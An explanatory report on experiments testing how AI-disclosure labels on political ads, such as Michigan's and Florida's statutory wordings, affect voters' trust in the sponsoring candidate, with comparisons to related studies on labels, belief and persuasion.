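# How AI-disclosure labels on political ads change voters' view of the candidate who runs them

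## What did the experiment test, and how?

In October 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy published an online experiment in which people rated invented political candidates. They rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when the candidates' ads carried a notice that the ads used AI or technical manipulation. When a labeled ad attacked an opponent, the attacker's ratings fell and the opponent's did not change.

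This report calls such a notice an AI label, though state laws usually call it a disclaimer. The sponsoring candidate is the one who runs the ad, and the attacked candidate is the opponent an attack ad criticises. Scott Babwah Brennen, the centre's director, wrote the study with Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid, according to the Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* (2024).

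### Why states began to require labels

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, pictures and recordings and produces new material of the same kind. A campaign can use it to make a real person appear to say something they never said, or simply to avoid paying for a film crew. The Brennan Center's *Generative AI Political Advertising* also notes that tools from Meta and Google make it easier to tailor messages to particular voters, and that cheap software lets a small campaign produce ads that once required a large digital team.

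The 2024 election produced both harmless and deceptive examples of AI-made campaign material, though few were found. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes an attempt to collect such material that yielded 71 items. They included the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, a political action committee's attack ad on X that used a deepfake (a synthetic likeness of a real person), and deceptively altered images from a candidate for governor. Also included were a congressional candidate's video overlaid with AI scenes and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model. Fully synthetic attack ads have since appeared in state politics. Bridge Michigan reports that the campaign of Nesbitt, a Republican who had entered the 2026 race for governor, released three against Benson in a single month, all with the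 legally required disclaimers.

Legislators had started to act well before the 2024 election. An article on the Election Law Blog cites the Voting Rights Lab, a voting-rights organisation, which was tracking more than 100 bills in 40 state legislatures after several prominent deepfakes. Congress did comparatively little. The R Street Institute, a think tank, says states preferred labels for constitutional reasons, since a ban on political speech could be challenged under the First Amendment, whereas a label leaves the ad on the air. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, vetoed an AI restriction on free-speech grounds. Twenty states had adopted disclaimer laws by the election, according to TechFreedom's *Assessing AI Labels on Political Ads in the 2024 Election* (2024).

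In an interview for Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen sorted the states' approaches into three types. A deception-only rule requires a label only when the AI content is deceptive. An all-use rule requires a label on any ad made with generative AI. A ban forbids deceptive uses.

An all-use rule would require a label both on an ad that uses AI to draw a sunrise behind a candidate's real speech and on one that uses AI to fabricate a clip of the opponent confessing to a crime. A deception-only rule would require a label only on the fake confession. A ban would keep the fake confession off the air but allow the sunrise ad. Most states with rules had chosen the deception-only approach.

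### A review that expected little from labels

Before testing such laws, Brennen had reviewed the evidence for them and come away doubtful. Brennen and Perault (2024) wrote *The new political ad machine*, a literature review first released in December 2023, when both worked at the University of North Carolina. They described four common fears about generative AI in political ads, which were that it might increase the volume of deceptive material, make falsehoods look more authentic, let advertisers aim them at smaller groups, and worsen racial or other bias. They then examined whether existing research supported the proposed remedies of watermarks, disclaimers and bans, and concluded that watermarks and disclaimers were "unlikely to significantly curb risks".

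That conclusion was extrapolated from studies of older kinds of political disclaimer, because almost nobody had yet tested AI disclaimers, and the review acknowledged large gaps in the research. Perault and Brennen (2023), summarizing the review in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, called for public funding for experiments on whether such interventions work. They also objected to the premise of technology-specific rules, arguing that a deceptive picture does the same damage whether it was made with a generative model or with Photoshop.

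The review also suggests that political ads do more to bring out voters and attract donations than to change minds, and that they probably have the most effect in minor local races, where voters know little about the candidates and see few other ads.

The experiment addressed this gap, and its ethics record predates the move to New York. NC TraCS Institute's *Influence of design elements and disclaimers on user assessment*, a University of North Carolina study listing, lists Brennen as principal investigator. The stated aim is to test "the effect and effectiveness of labels on political ads", and participants are adults across the United States, by invitation only. The listing does not mention New York University, but the investigator and subject match so closely that it very likely concerns the same project. It is a recruitment and ethics entry and contains no hypotheses, unlike a preregistration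 (a public record in which researchers commit to their predictions before seeing any data).

### What participants saw and what they answered

More than 1,000 people took part online. Each watched two ads for fictional candidates in fictional races for county commission, the elected board that governs a county. The states and districts were real. Because the candidates were fictional, no participant arrived with an opinion of them, so whatever a participant thought of them must have come from the ad, the party and the label. Brennen does not explain the choice of office in the Marketplace interview, but in his review he had expected ads to matter most in this kind of race.

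The researchers varied two things:

- **The label.** An ad carried the wording from Michigan's law, the wording from Florida's law, or no label.
- **The party.** The candidate appeared to be a Republican, a Democrat, or someone with no clear affiliation.

If the team used every combination, each ad had nine versions. After watching, participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates seemed and how accurate the ad was. They also said whether they would share, like or flag the ad if they saw it on social media. According to The Washington Post, they were also asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Finally, participants guessed which technologies had produced the ads and gave their views on the three kinds of law.

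In an experiment, chance decides who sees the label, so the two groups will be alike, on average, in age, party, distrust of technology and everything else, measured or unmeasured. If the average trust rating is lower in the labelled group, by more than chance would explain, then the label lowered it. Comparing real ads with and without labels would be less reliable, because campaigns that use AI may be poorer, nastier or worse at making ads, and any of these could lower a candidate's ratings even if the label had no effect.

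The experiment isolates the effect of the label by holding the footage constant; it does not measure the effect of using AI. A campaign deciding whether to use AI would also need to know whether the AI version is a better or worse ad than the one it would otherwise have filmed, which can't be learned by comparing labelled and unlabelled copies. The comparison is more relevant to a legislator, because a disclosure law adds words to an ad that may otherwise stay the same. Randomisation does not make the participants representative of American voters or turn a rating given minutes after one viewing into a prediction about election day.

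Brennen describes one online experiment, and POLITICO Tech's *How AI-generated ads can 'backfire' on politicians* (2024) also describes one, with two fake ads. It is less clear how the two ads differed. At least one was an attack ad. The researchers also reported that labels hurt candidates for "both deceptive and more harmless uses of generative AI", which suggests that one ad was meant to show a deceptive use and the other a harmless one. If the attack ad was also the deceptive one, a difference in results between the two ads could come from the attack, the deception, or anything else that differed between the videos. Comparisons between labelled and unlabelled copies of the same ad would not have this problem.

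Brennen's interview and the press coverage do not give the source of the sample, the dates of the fieldwork, the number of people who saw each version or the rating scales. They also leave unclear whether the researchers actually made the ads with AI. That matters less for comparing the labels, since every group watched the same material, than for judging how far the results apply to ads that look synthetic even without a label.

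The missing group sizes matter more. If the team divided 1,000 people evenly, about 333 saw a given ad under each label condition, and about 111 saw each combination of label and party. Comparing two groups of 333 gives the conventional four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary). With 111 in each group, the difference has to be nearly two fifths of a standard deviation for the same chance. Pooling each person's ratings of two ads would lower both thresholds somewhat. Still, researchers can use a study of this size to test whether labels matter overall much more reliably than to test which party's voters they affect, and Brennen describes the effects as small.

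Brennen's remarks to Marketplace are the only source on what the team expected. He said that the pattern by party was the exact opposite of the team's hypothesis, and that they had no hypothesis that labels would hurt the attacking candidate. The finding about attack ads may be true, but researchers who measure several outcomes across several groups will sometimes find a striking pattern by chance, so it needs replication more than a confirmed prediction would.

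### The two labels, phrase by phrase

Both labels are a single sentence about "this video", and they have little else in common.

| | Michigan label | Florida label |
|---|---|---|
| What someone did to the video | "manipulated" | "created" |
| With what | "technical means" | "generative artificial intelligence" |
| How much of it | no mention | "in whole or in part" |
| Whether the events are real | "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" | no mention |

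The Michigan label tells viewers that the scene is false but not that AI was involved, because "technical means" could include ordinary video editing. The Florida label discloses the use of AI but doesn't indicate whether to believe the ad. Its phrase "in whole or in part" adds to the uncertainty because it could describe an AI-drawn sunrise or a wholly fabricated speech. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, Amy Keith of Common Cause Florida, a civic group, complained to Orlando Weekly that the wording doesn't tell viewers that the information is false or manipulated.

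*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process-based labels, which explain how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn of its potential to mislead. The Florida label is purely process-based. The Michigan label combines a vague description of the process with a very pointed warning.

Because the labels differ in four respects, the experiment can show that one hurts the candidate more than the other, but not which words are responsible. Brennen guesses that "manipulated" communicates a lot. That is plausible, but the flat statement that the events did not occur seems at least as likely to put viewers off. Testing the two separately would require more labels, such as one that includes "manipulated" but makes no claim about what occurred.

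The wording of Florida's label would suit a rule covering all uses of AI, but on paper the state's law is much closer to a deception-only rule. Its section on the *Use of artificial intelligence* applies only if the content appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur, so an AI-generated sunrise would need no label. The text of a companion bill in the Florida Senate adds that the content's maker must have intended to injure a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue. Brennen, by contrast, described the laws to Marketplace as requiring a label only on deceptive uses in Michigan and on all uses in Florida.

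Michigan has two relevant laws. *Distribution of materially deceptive media* prohibits knowingly distributing deceptive media within 90 days of an election with the intent to harm a candidate and mislead voters, unless the media carries a label. The Elias Law Group, a law firm, notes that this covers free social media posts as well as paid ads. House Bill 5141 (Michigan Legislature, 2023) requires political ads generated wholly or substantially by AI to disclose that, whether or not they are deceptive. This is closer to a rule covering all uses of AI, but its wording is not one of the two that the researchers reportedly tested. "Michigan label" and "Florida label" are therefore best read as names for two label wordings, and a difference in their effects would not show which kind of law works better.

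House Bill 5144 (Michigan Legislature, 2023), the source of the tested Michigan wording, allows a campaign to use that wording or write its own equivalent. In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. Neither Brennen's interview nor the press coverage gives the size of the labels in the experiment or how long they stayed on screen. Size and duration could change the result considerably, because many participants, according to Brennen, did not notice the labels.

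## How much did the labels hurt the candidate, and why?

*In Disclaimers We Trust* found that the labels slightly lowered participants' ratings of both the ad and the candidate who ran it. Participants trusted and liked the candidates less, and generally rated labelled ads as less accurate. They were also less inclined to like the ads on social media and more inclined to flag or report them. TechFreedom (2024), a group opposed to a proposed federal labelling rule, quoted the report's summary in comments to the Federal Communications Commission.

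The quoted summary gives only the direction of each change, and Brennen called the effects "pretty small" in his Marketplace interview. Neither source gives a figure for the drop in trust or appeal, either overall or for each label.

The sample size does set a rough lower limit on any statistically significant drop. If the team divided participants evenly, about 667 people saw a given ad with one of the labels and 333 saw it without. With groups of that size, a drop that passed the usual significance test was probably at least about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about a tenth if the team pooled both ads. For example, if participants used a seven-point scale and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tenth would be 0.15 points, roughly what would happen if one viewer in seven marked the candidate down by a single point.

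All five reported changes went against the sponsoring candidate. This is some evidence that the labels hurt the candidate, but it is weaker than five separate studies would provide because the same people gave all the answers. Someone who distrusts a candidate will usually also doubt the ad and decline to like it.

The answers about liking and flagging also measure only intentions. Reporting an ad on a real platform means opening a menu and choosing a reason, and many people who tell a survey they would do this never will. The team asked about sharing too, but the summary doesn't mention an effect on it, perhaps because the team found none. The press accounts give no result for the question about voting. The evidence therefore concerns impressions of a candidate and doesn't show whether the labels change votes.

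### Attack ads and the backfire effect

Brennen told Marketplace that the result for attack ads surprised him most. Without a label, participants rated the attacker and the attacked candidate about equally on trustworthiness and appeal. With a label, the attacker's ratings fell significantly and the attacked candidate's stayed where they were. The researchers called this the backfire effect. (Psychologists often use the same term for something else, a correction that strengthens the false belief it was meant to correct.)

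Brennen's fuller account to Marketplace shows that the label opened a gap between the two candidates only by lowering ratings of the attacker. In made-up numbers, both candidates might start at 4.0, after which the label takes the attacker to 3.8 and leaves the attacked candidate at 4.0. Brennen also told The Washington Post, in a remark carried by Slashdot, that participants rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker, which on its own could suggest that the label had helped the attacked candidate.

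Participants apparently thought less of the attacker when the ad was labeled, but no better of the target. This is a little odd if the label worked by making people disbelieve the ad. If an ad shows a candidate confessing to a crime, and a label states that the confession never took place, viewers who believe the label should think better of that candidate than viewers who saw the ad without it.

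However, the attack may have done no damage for the label to undo. To check, the team would have needed ratings of the attacked candidate from people who had not seen the attack, and Brennen describes no such group. The equal ratings without a label could mean that the attack hurt neither candidate or that it hurt both by the same amount.

The study was also probably too small to detect a rise of a twentieth of a standard deviation in the attacked candidate's ratings, so its finding of "no change" doesn't rule out a small effect. A significant fall for the attacker and a non-significant change for the attacked candidate don't establish that the label affected the two differently. The researchers would have to compare the two changes directly, and neither Brennen's interview nor the press coverage mentions such a test. I would put more weight on the attacker's fall than on the finding of no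 change for the attacked candidate.

The drop in participants' opinion of the attacker was not predicted, and it comes from at most two ads, so some feature of one script, such as an especially unfair accusation, could have contributed to it. The use of invented candidates may also have contributed, because participants had only the ad to go on, while a voter who has supported a real attacker for ten years has other reasons to trust her.

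### Which viewers marked the candidate down

The labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no clear party, but not necessarily of candidates from the opposing party. The researchers had predicted the reverse, presumably because partisans tend to excuse their own side and look for faults in the other.

Brennen's explanation is a floor effect, meaning that ratings near the bottom of the scale have little room to fall. He told Marketplace that participants came in with a low opinion of the other party's candidates, so "there was really nowhere for those assessments to go". On a scale from 1 to 7, a viewer who would rate an opponent 1 without a label can't give a lower rating after seeing one.

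This explanation is plausible, but Brennen arrived at it after seeing the results, and another fits them equally well. Viewers may have already assumed that the other party's ads were deceptive, in which case they would have learned nothing new from the label, even if their ratings had room to fall. The distribution of ratings could help show which explanation is right. If most participants rated unlabelled opponents 1 or 2, the floor effect looks likely. If most rated them 3 or 4, the ratings had plenty of room to fall and something else kept them from falling. Answers about flagging offer another check, because a person who distrusts a candidate may still have been undecided about reporting the ad.

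A third possibility is that splitting the sample by party left groups too small to reliably detect a modest drop for opposing candidates.

The party pattern and the Washington Post account in Slashdot, according to which labels largely hurt candidates "across the board", can both be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a label lowers a candidate's rating by 0.2 points among viewers of the same party and has no effect on the other party's viewers, and that the audience is evenly divided. A candidate of either party then loses 0.1 points on average, entirely because of viewers from their own party. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes opinions as worse or unchanged whatever the candidate's party, which is compatible with this reading.

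If the pattern is real, the small effect matters somewhat more. Political ads probably matter most for turnout and fundraising, as Brennen's review suggested, and he told Marketplace that campaigns make such ads for their own supporters. These are the viewers who reacted to the label. A Democrat who trusts the Democratic candidate slightly less will probably still not vote Republican, but might not donate or might stay at home. The experiment measured neither donations nor turnout, so these consequences are possible but untested.

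### How many viewers noticed the label

Brennen attributes the small effects partly to inattention. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, reports him still saying that voters typically don't notice disclaimer labels in ads.

The only figure comes from Engadget, which reports that as many as 37% of "the respondents" did not recall seeing any language about AI. Engadget does not specify which respondents, and the answer changes what the number means:

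- **Everyone in the study.** Some participants may have seen two unlabelled ads and correctly remembered no label. If the team assigned labels to the two ads independently, this would be about one participant in nine, and only about 29% of those who did see a label would have failed to recall it.
- **Everyone who saw a label.** The figure would then be the share of labelled viewers who missed the notice or forgot it.
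- **Viewers of one particular label.** "As many as" suggests the highest of several rates. If that rate came from the Michigan label, some of the 37% may have read it perfectly well, because it contains no language about AI.

Brennen's comment about unnoticed labels makes the first reading less likely, but nothing in the coverage decides between the other two.

The figure matters because viewers who miss a label dilute its measured effect. Here is an illustrative calculation, using an invented drop. Suppose that 37% of labelled viewers miss the label, that it has no effect on them, and that the average rating in the whole labelled group is 0.10 points lower than in the unlabelled group. The remaining 63% must account for the entire drop:

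0.10 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.16 points

So the label would lower ratings by about 0.16 points among people who saw it, which is more than 50% larger than the average effect. That would still be a small effect, so inattention may have reduced the average, but it can't have hidden a large effect.

The participants who noticed the label were not a random group. People who read small print may already be more suspicious of politicians, so comparing participants who remembered a label with those who were never shown one could distort the estimate of its effect. Dividing the average drop by the share who noticed the label avoids this problem, provided that the label had no effect on everyone else.

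Recall is an imperfect measure of noticing, though. A viewer can read a label, think less of the candidate and forget the wording a few minutes later. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photo or a matching AI image, some with a credit or label. Participants later remembered poorly where the picture came from.

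Other participants may say they remember a label because the question leads them to expect one. Forgetting makes the estimated drop too large. If half of the 37% who didn't report seeing the label had seen it, the drop among those who saw it would be about 0.12 points instead of 0.16. False memories make the estimate too small. If 10% of the people shown the label had missed it but said they remembered it, the drop would be about 0.19 points. Answers from participants whose ad had no label could show how common such false memories are.

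Voters outside the experiment may notice the label more or less often than participants did. The researchers asked participants to watch the ads, whereas voters may be looking at their phones or about to skip to the next video. But a campaign can show a voter the same ad twenty times, which gives the voter more chances to read the label and more time to get used to it. We can't tell from an experiment with one viewing which of these matters more.

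### Why the ratings fell

Brennen told Marketplace that there were "pretty significant differences" between the Michigan and Florida labels. He did not say outright which one hurt candidates more, but his guess about the word "manipulated" implies that Michigan's did.

The team asked participants which technologies might have produced the ads. Those who saw the Michigan label generally chose technologies such as video editing, as did those who saw no label. Participants did not assume that AI was involved unless a label mentioned it.

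Knowing whether each label lowered ratings on its own would help test the most obvious explanation, that people distrust AI and therefore distrust candidates who use it. If the Michigan label lowered ratings, distrust of AI can't have been the main reason, because most people who saw that label were not thinking about AI. If the Florida label lowered ratings, the word "manipulated" can't fully explain the harm, because the Florida label doesn't contain it. The researchers' summary describes harm from AI disclaimers in general. If this holds for each label separately, no explanation based on one word or one technology is enough.

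Several explanations are still possible, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Sponsor's ratings with the Florida label | Sponsor's ratings with the Michigan label | Attacked candidate's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers distrust AI | Fall | Change little | No change |
| Viewers infer that the sponsor is dishonest | Fall slightly, since AI use need not be deceptive | Fall more | No change |
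| The word "manipulated" puts viewers off | No change | Fall | No change |
| Viewers believe the ad less | Fall if the ad praised the sponsor | Fall more if the ad praised the sponsor | Rise if the attack had done damage |
| Any official notice makes viewers wary | Fall | Fall equally | No change |

The attack-ad result is evidence against the idea that viewers simply believed the ad less, but it isn't decisive because the attack may not have hurt its target. The difference between the labels suggests that a general wariness of notices wasn't the only cause, though it may have contributed. The researchers wrote in their summary that their results broadly match those for funding disclosures, which show who paid for an ad and have nothing to do with AI. To isolate the effect of a general wariness of notices, the team would have needed to show some participants a neutral notice, but Brennen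 describes only the two AI labels and the unlabelled version.

I think the best explanation for the results taken together is that voters see the label as a sign that the sponsor is dishonest. That would explain why the attacker suffered and the target did not benefit, and why an accusation of manipulation in the label might do more harm than a mention of software alone. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* offers some indirect support from outside politics. Participants rated pictures lower in quality when they learned that AI had made them, but on average they did not find the people shown less trustworthy. Knowing that someone used AI apparently does not always damage their reputation. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who knew little about AI also rated the person lower, so distrust of the technology may matter for part of the public.

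The experiment can't separate this inference from a dislike of the word "manipulated", because both would make the Michigan label more harmful. The researchers found the same pattern for deceptive and more harmless uses of AI, which suggests that viewers were not just punishing deception. But the Michigan label states that the events in the video did not occur, whatever the ad contains, so viewers who see it on a harmless ad may reasonably conclude that the ad is false and blame the candidate. Only the Florida label on the harmless ad fairly tests whether people penalise innocent uses of AI, and the researchers' summary does not give that result separately.

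At least some evidence suggests that a label can do harm by itself. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes research by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make political ads and have an interest in the result. Viewers reported more mistrust of an ad's message when it carried an AI disclosure, even if the ad contained no AI-generated material.

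## Do other experiments find the same thing?

Most later experiments also found that an AI label makes people trust an ad, article or picture less. They provide much less support for the finding that viewers turn against the sponsoring candidate, because the researchers usually asked about something else, such as whether a claim was accurate, whether a policy was a good idea or how much people liked a party.

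### A mayoral ad made with and without AI

The closest test is the study mentioned earlier by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). According to Campaigns & Elections, the researchers produced a mock ad for a mayoral race in which a candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. They made one version without AI and another with the same script but with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI. Different viewers saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

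Approval of the ad's message fell sharply as soon as the label appeared. Viewers also paid closer attention at that point, which the researchers took to mean that the label made them examine the ad more critically.

The label also increased mistrust when the ad was made without AI, so the label's wording alone seems to be enough to do harm. If labels did harm only by making viewers look for flaws in synthetic footage, such as lips that don't match the words, a label on ordinary footage should have done little damage, because viewers would have found no such flaws.

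Recording approval moment by moment ties its fall to the label more closely than a questionnaire at the end could. But the candidate might have said something unpopular just as the label appeared, so a comparison with people who watched the same seconds without a label is still needed. Approval might also have recovered before the ad ended, in which case the average drop over the whole ad could be much smaller than the initial drop.

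*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a laboratory study, also suggests that labels act quickly. It recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at faces with correct and incorrect AI labels. It linked the labels to brain signals associated with categorising and re-evaluating a picture, but not to a later signal associated with emotion. This fits the idea that viewers use a label as information about what they are seeing. However, rating a stranger's face is very different from judging a politician.

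In the AAPC study, labels in larger type measurably reduced trust, while many viewers missed the smaller ones. This supports Brennen's view that inattention helped keep the effects small in the New York University (NYU) experiment. Viewers who knew more about technology were also less likely to report a loss of trust.

The study can't show which words hurt the candidate. The foundation chose the "least descriptive and most generic" disclosure that state laws required, but generic wording isn't necessarily mild. The notice contains both "manipulated", the word Brennen suspected in the Michigan label, and a reference to AI, like the Florida label.

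The published accounts report that trust in the ad and its message fell "sharply", but they don't give the number of viewers or the size of any effect. They also don't give separate ratings of the two candidates. The study therefore supports the NYU finding that labels make ads less credible, but it doesn't test the backfire effect, even though the script mentioned an opponent.

Many of the AAPC's members, whose work these rules restrict, use AI. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 213 members, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that 59% of the consultants surveyed used AI at least weekly. Only 15% named creative content as a valuable use, so most were not relying on it to make ads. A sponsor with a stake in the result can still run a sound experiment, but the missing numbers matter more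 when readers have reason to check them.

AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) describes the work as the first practitioner-led controlled study of its kind. Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* calls it the first empirical research on how AI disclosures affect voter trust, which is wrong because the NYU results came out in 2024. AAPC has publicised those results to its members.

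In a test on commercial video ads, by contrast, AI labels did not hurt the ads' performance. TV Technology's *Study* covers the test, which had 900 American respondents and four labels. The labels were a text notice in the first three seconds, one from the fourth to the sixth second, one throughout, and an icon throughout. If the researchers divided respondents evenly among the four labels and an unlabelled version, each group had about 180 people, and a comparison of two such groups would often miss any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The effects in the NYU experiment could easily have been smaller than that. Labels may also affect the two kinds of ad differently, since people expect a shampoo commercial to be staged and may expect a political ad to show things that happened.

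### Labels and belief in what people see

Wittenberg and colleagues provide the best evidence on the wording of labels. They ran two experiments in late 2023, with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans, using real social media posts with AI-made images that fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Each participant saw one post, with or without a label, and said how likely they were to share or like it. Participants then did a short, unrelated task before rating how much they believed the post's claims, so the effects on belief lasted at least that long.

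In the first experiment, a label describing the image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A label that didn't mention AI but said the media "was altered, manipulated, or fabricated" lowered it by 0.27, and the difference was statistically significant. The two labels differ in much the same way as Florida's and Michigan's, which makes it more plausible that Michigan's wording did more damage in the NYU experiment. The result doesn't show whether "manipulated" was the reason, because the label also included "fabricated".

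The second experiment varied the parts of the label separately. Telling people that an image was AI-generated lowered belief, and so did telling them that it could mislead. A label with both messages lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The warning had less effect when the label also mentioned AI than when it appeared alone, perhaps because many people took "AI-generated" as a hint that the image was false.

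The label that mentioned only AI had almost no effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI reduced both. If ads work the same way, the Michigan label may explain most of the NYU team's finding that people were less willing to like labelled ads. Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants thought of the person who had posted the image, but they suggest that labels might affect that too.

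Results for labels on text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which makes its results easier to generalise than those from volunteers on a survey website. Participants read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever their income) in the style of a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report.

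The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on general concern about online misinformation. The label did not lower accuracy ratings noticeably more when the article argued for one side.

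Half the participants read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. The researchers expected this to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the loss in perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, which implies a loss of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. In mid-2024, 53% of participants said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. The AAPC result for viewers familiar with technology is similar, so part of the penalty may come from novelty and may shrink as people get used to AI.

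### Labels and changes of mind

An ad can lose credibility and still persuade. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of about 100 words written by GPT-4o, and rated the policy again. The four topics were geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media companies. The researchers chose topics that were not very polarised so that opinions would have room to change.

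One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third read nothing about the author. Few people could have missed the label, because participants first had to choose which of ten supposed models or experts they would hear from. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. In a preprint with the same title, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) give the figures for each group:

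| What participants read about the author | Average rise in support | Rated accuracy of the message |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 |
| A human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 |
| Nothing | 9.35 | 63.9 |

After adjusting for topic and earlier opinions, the researchers estimated that the AI label raised support by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label may therefore have made the message slightly less persuasive, but it probably didn't reduce the message's effect by more than about a fifth. It also had no significant effect on willingness to share the message.

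The American experiment's results on accuracy conflict with the British ones. Both teams asked how accurate a text was, so a difference in what they measured can't explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues found a drop equivalent to about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, the AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.4 points, and the published standard errors make a true drop of 4 points unlikely.

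Two differences between the studies could account for this. "An expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds like a recommendation, unlike a bare credit to ChatGPT. Participants in the American study also knew the technology better, and about 81% had used a chatbot. Among British participants who had read the explanation of AI, the penalty was only about 2% of the scale, which is too small for the American data to rule out.

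Neither explanation would reassure a candidate who has to use the Michigan label, since viewers would not read it as a recommendation. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that the label may not have made their messages less persuasive because the messages relied on statistics and quotations, which readers can weigh whoever wrote them. An attack ad that relies on an ominous voice and an unflattering picture may lose more of its effect once viewers doubt it, because it gives them less evidence to weigh.

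### Does deceptive AI use cost a party support?

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports the result that looks most at odds with the NYU experiment. In June 2024 the researchers recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some participants read a short text about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others read one about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Participants then said how favourably they viewed each party.

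Participants' opinions of the party responsible did not fall significantly, whether they supported it, opposed it or were independent. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data can exclude an effect large enough to matter, also showed no substantial change in any group, so the result is more informative than an ordinary failure to find a difference. After reading about their own party's conduct, Democrats and Republicans saw it as a greater violation of campaign norms, but they didn't like the party any less.

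In the NYU experiment, by contrast, people marked down candidates from their own party. The most likely reason for the difference is that people have formed their opinions of the Democratic and Republican parties over years, so one paragraph about some candidates does little to change them, whereas the NYU participants had to judge the candidate from the ad alone. If this is right, labels should hurt unknown candidates more than famous ones. Alternatively, people may have blamed the individual candidates but not their party, in which case both results could be correct. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the candidates, so their results can't rule this out.

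The format may matter too. The researchers acknowledge that short texts could understate the effect of seeing vivid material repeatedly. But their texts described outright deception, a more serious charge than the one in the Florida label.

A separate survey of 1,199 Americans by the same team helps explain why labels might hurt candidates who use AI harmlessly. A majority of respondents (57%) saw even benign deepfakes as a violation of campaign norms, compared with about 68% for deepfakes that attack an opponent.

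### Why the results can all hold

A viewer who sees a labelled ad can draw at least three separate conclusions: that the pictures may not be real, that the sponsor is the sort of person who fakes pictures, and that the ad's argument is wrong. She can draw the first without the second, since a candidate may have an innocent reason for using AI. She can also draw either or both without the third. For example, if an ad uses an AI-made picture of a flooded street to argue for better drains, she can dismiss the picture, think less of the candidate and still want better drains.

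This would explain why Wang and colleagues found lower perceived accuracy but no loss of support for basic income, and why a policy message can remain persuasive under a label that would hurt voters' view of a candidate. Readers can base an opinion about policy on the argument, their values and what they already knew. Their trust in an unfamiliar candidate depends much more on how the candidate seems to behave, and a label is partly information about that.

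The explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. To do so, a researcher would have to show viewers one labelled ad and ask each of them whether it was accurate, whether they trusted its sponsor and whether they agreed with its argument. The existing studies measured different outcomes, but they also differed in label wording, medium and participants, any of which could explain some of the differences in results.

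### What happens to content without a label

Labels could also change how people see unlabelled material. If some posts carry an AI label, viewers may assume the rest are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. This matters in campaigns because the most common labelling rules cover only deceptive content, so much AI material goes unlabelled.

*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested for this effect among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant judged whether the events in twelve mostly political posts had really happened. Six posts had authentic images and six had images that were AI-made or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

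Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The similar effects are some evidence against the idea that harsher wording always does more harm, although the text under the "Misleading" label said only that the post might mislead. Participants who saw labels also rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images.

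The rise in belief was statistically significant for unlabelled authentic photographs, which is welcome because people became more likely to believe something true. For unlabelled AI images, where a rise would be a problem, it was about half as large and not significant. The study was too small to establish that the two differ, so it doesn't show how much a deceptive campaign would gain by leaving its labels off.

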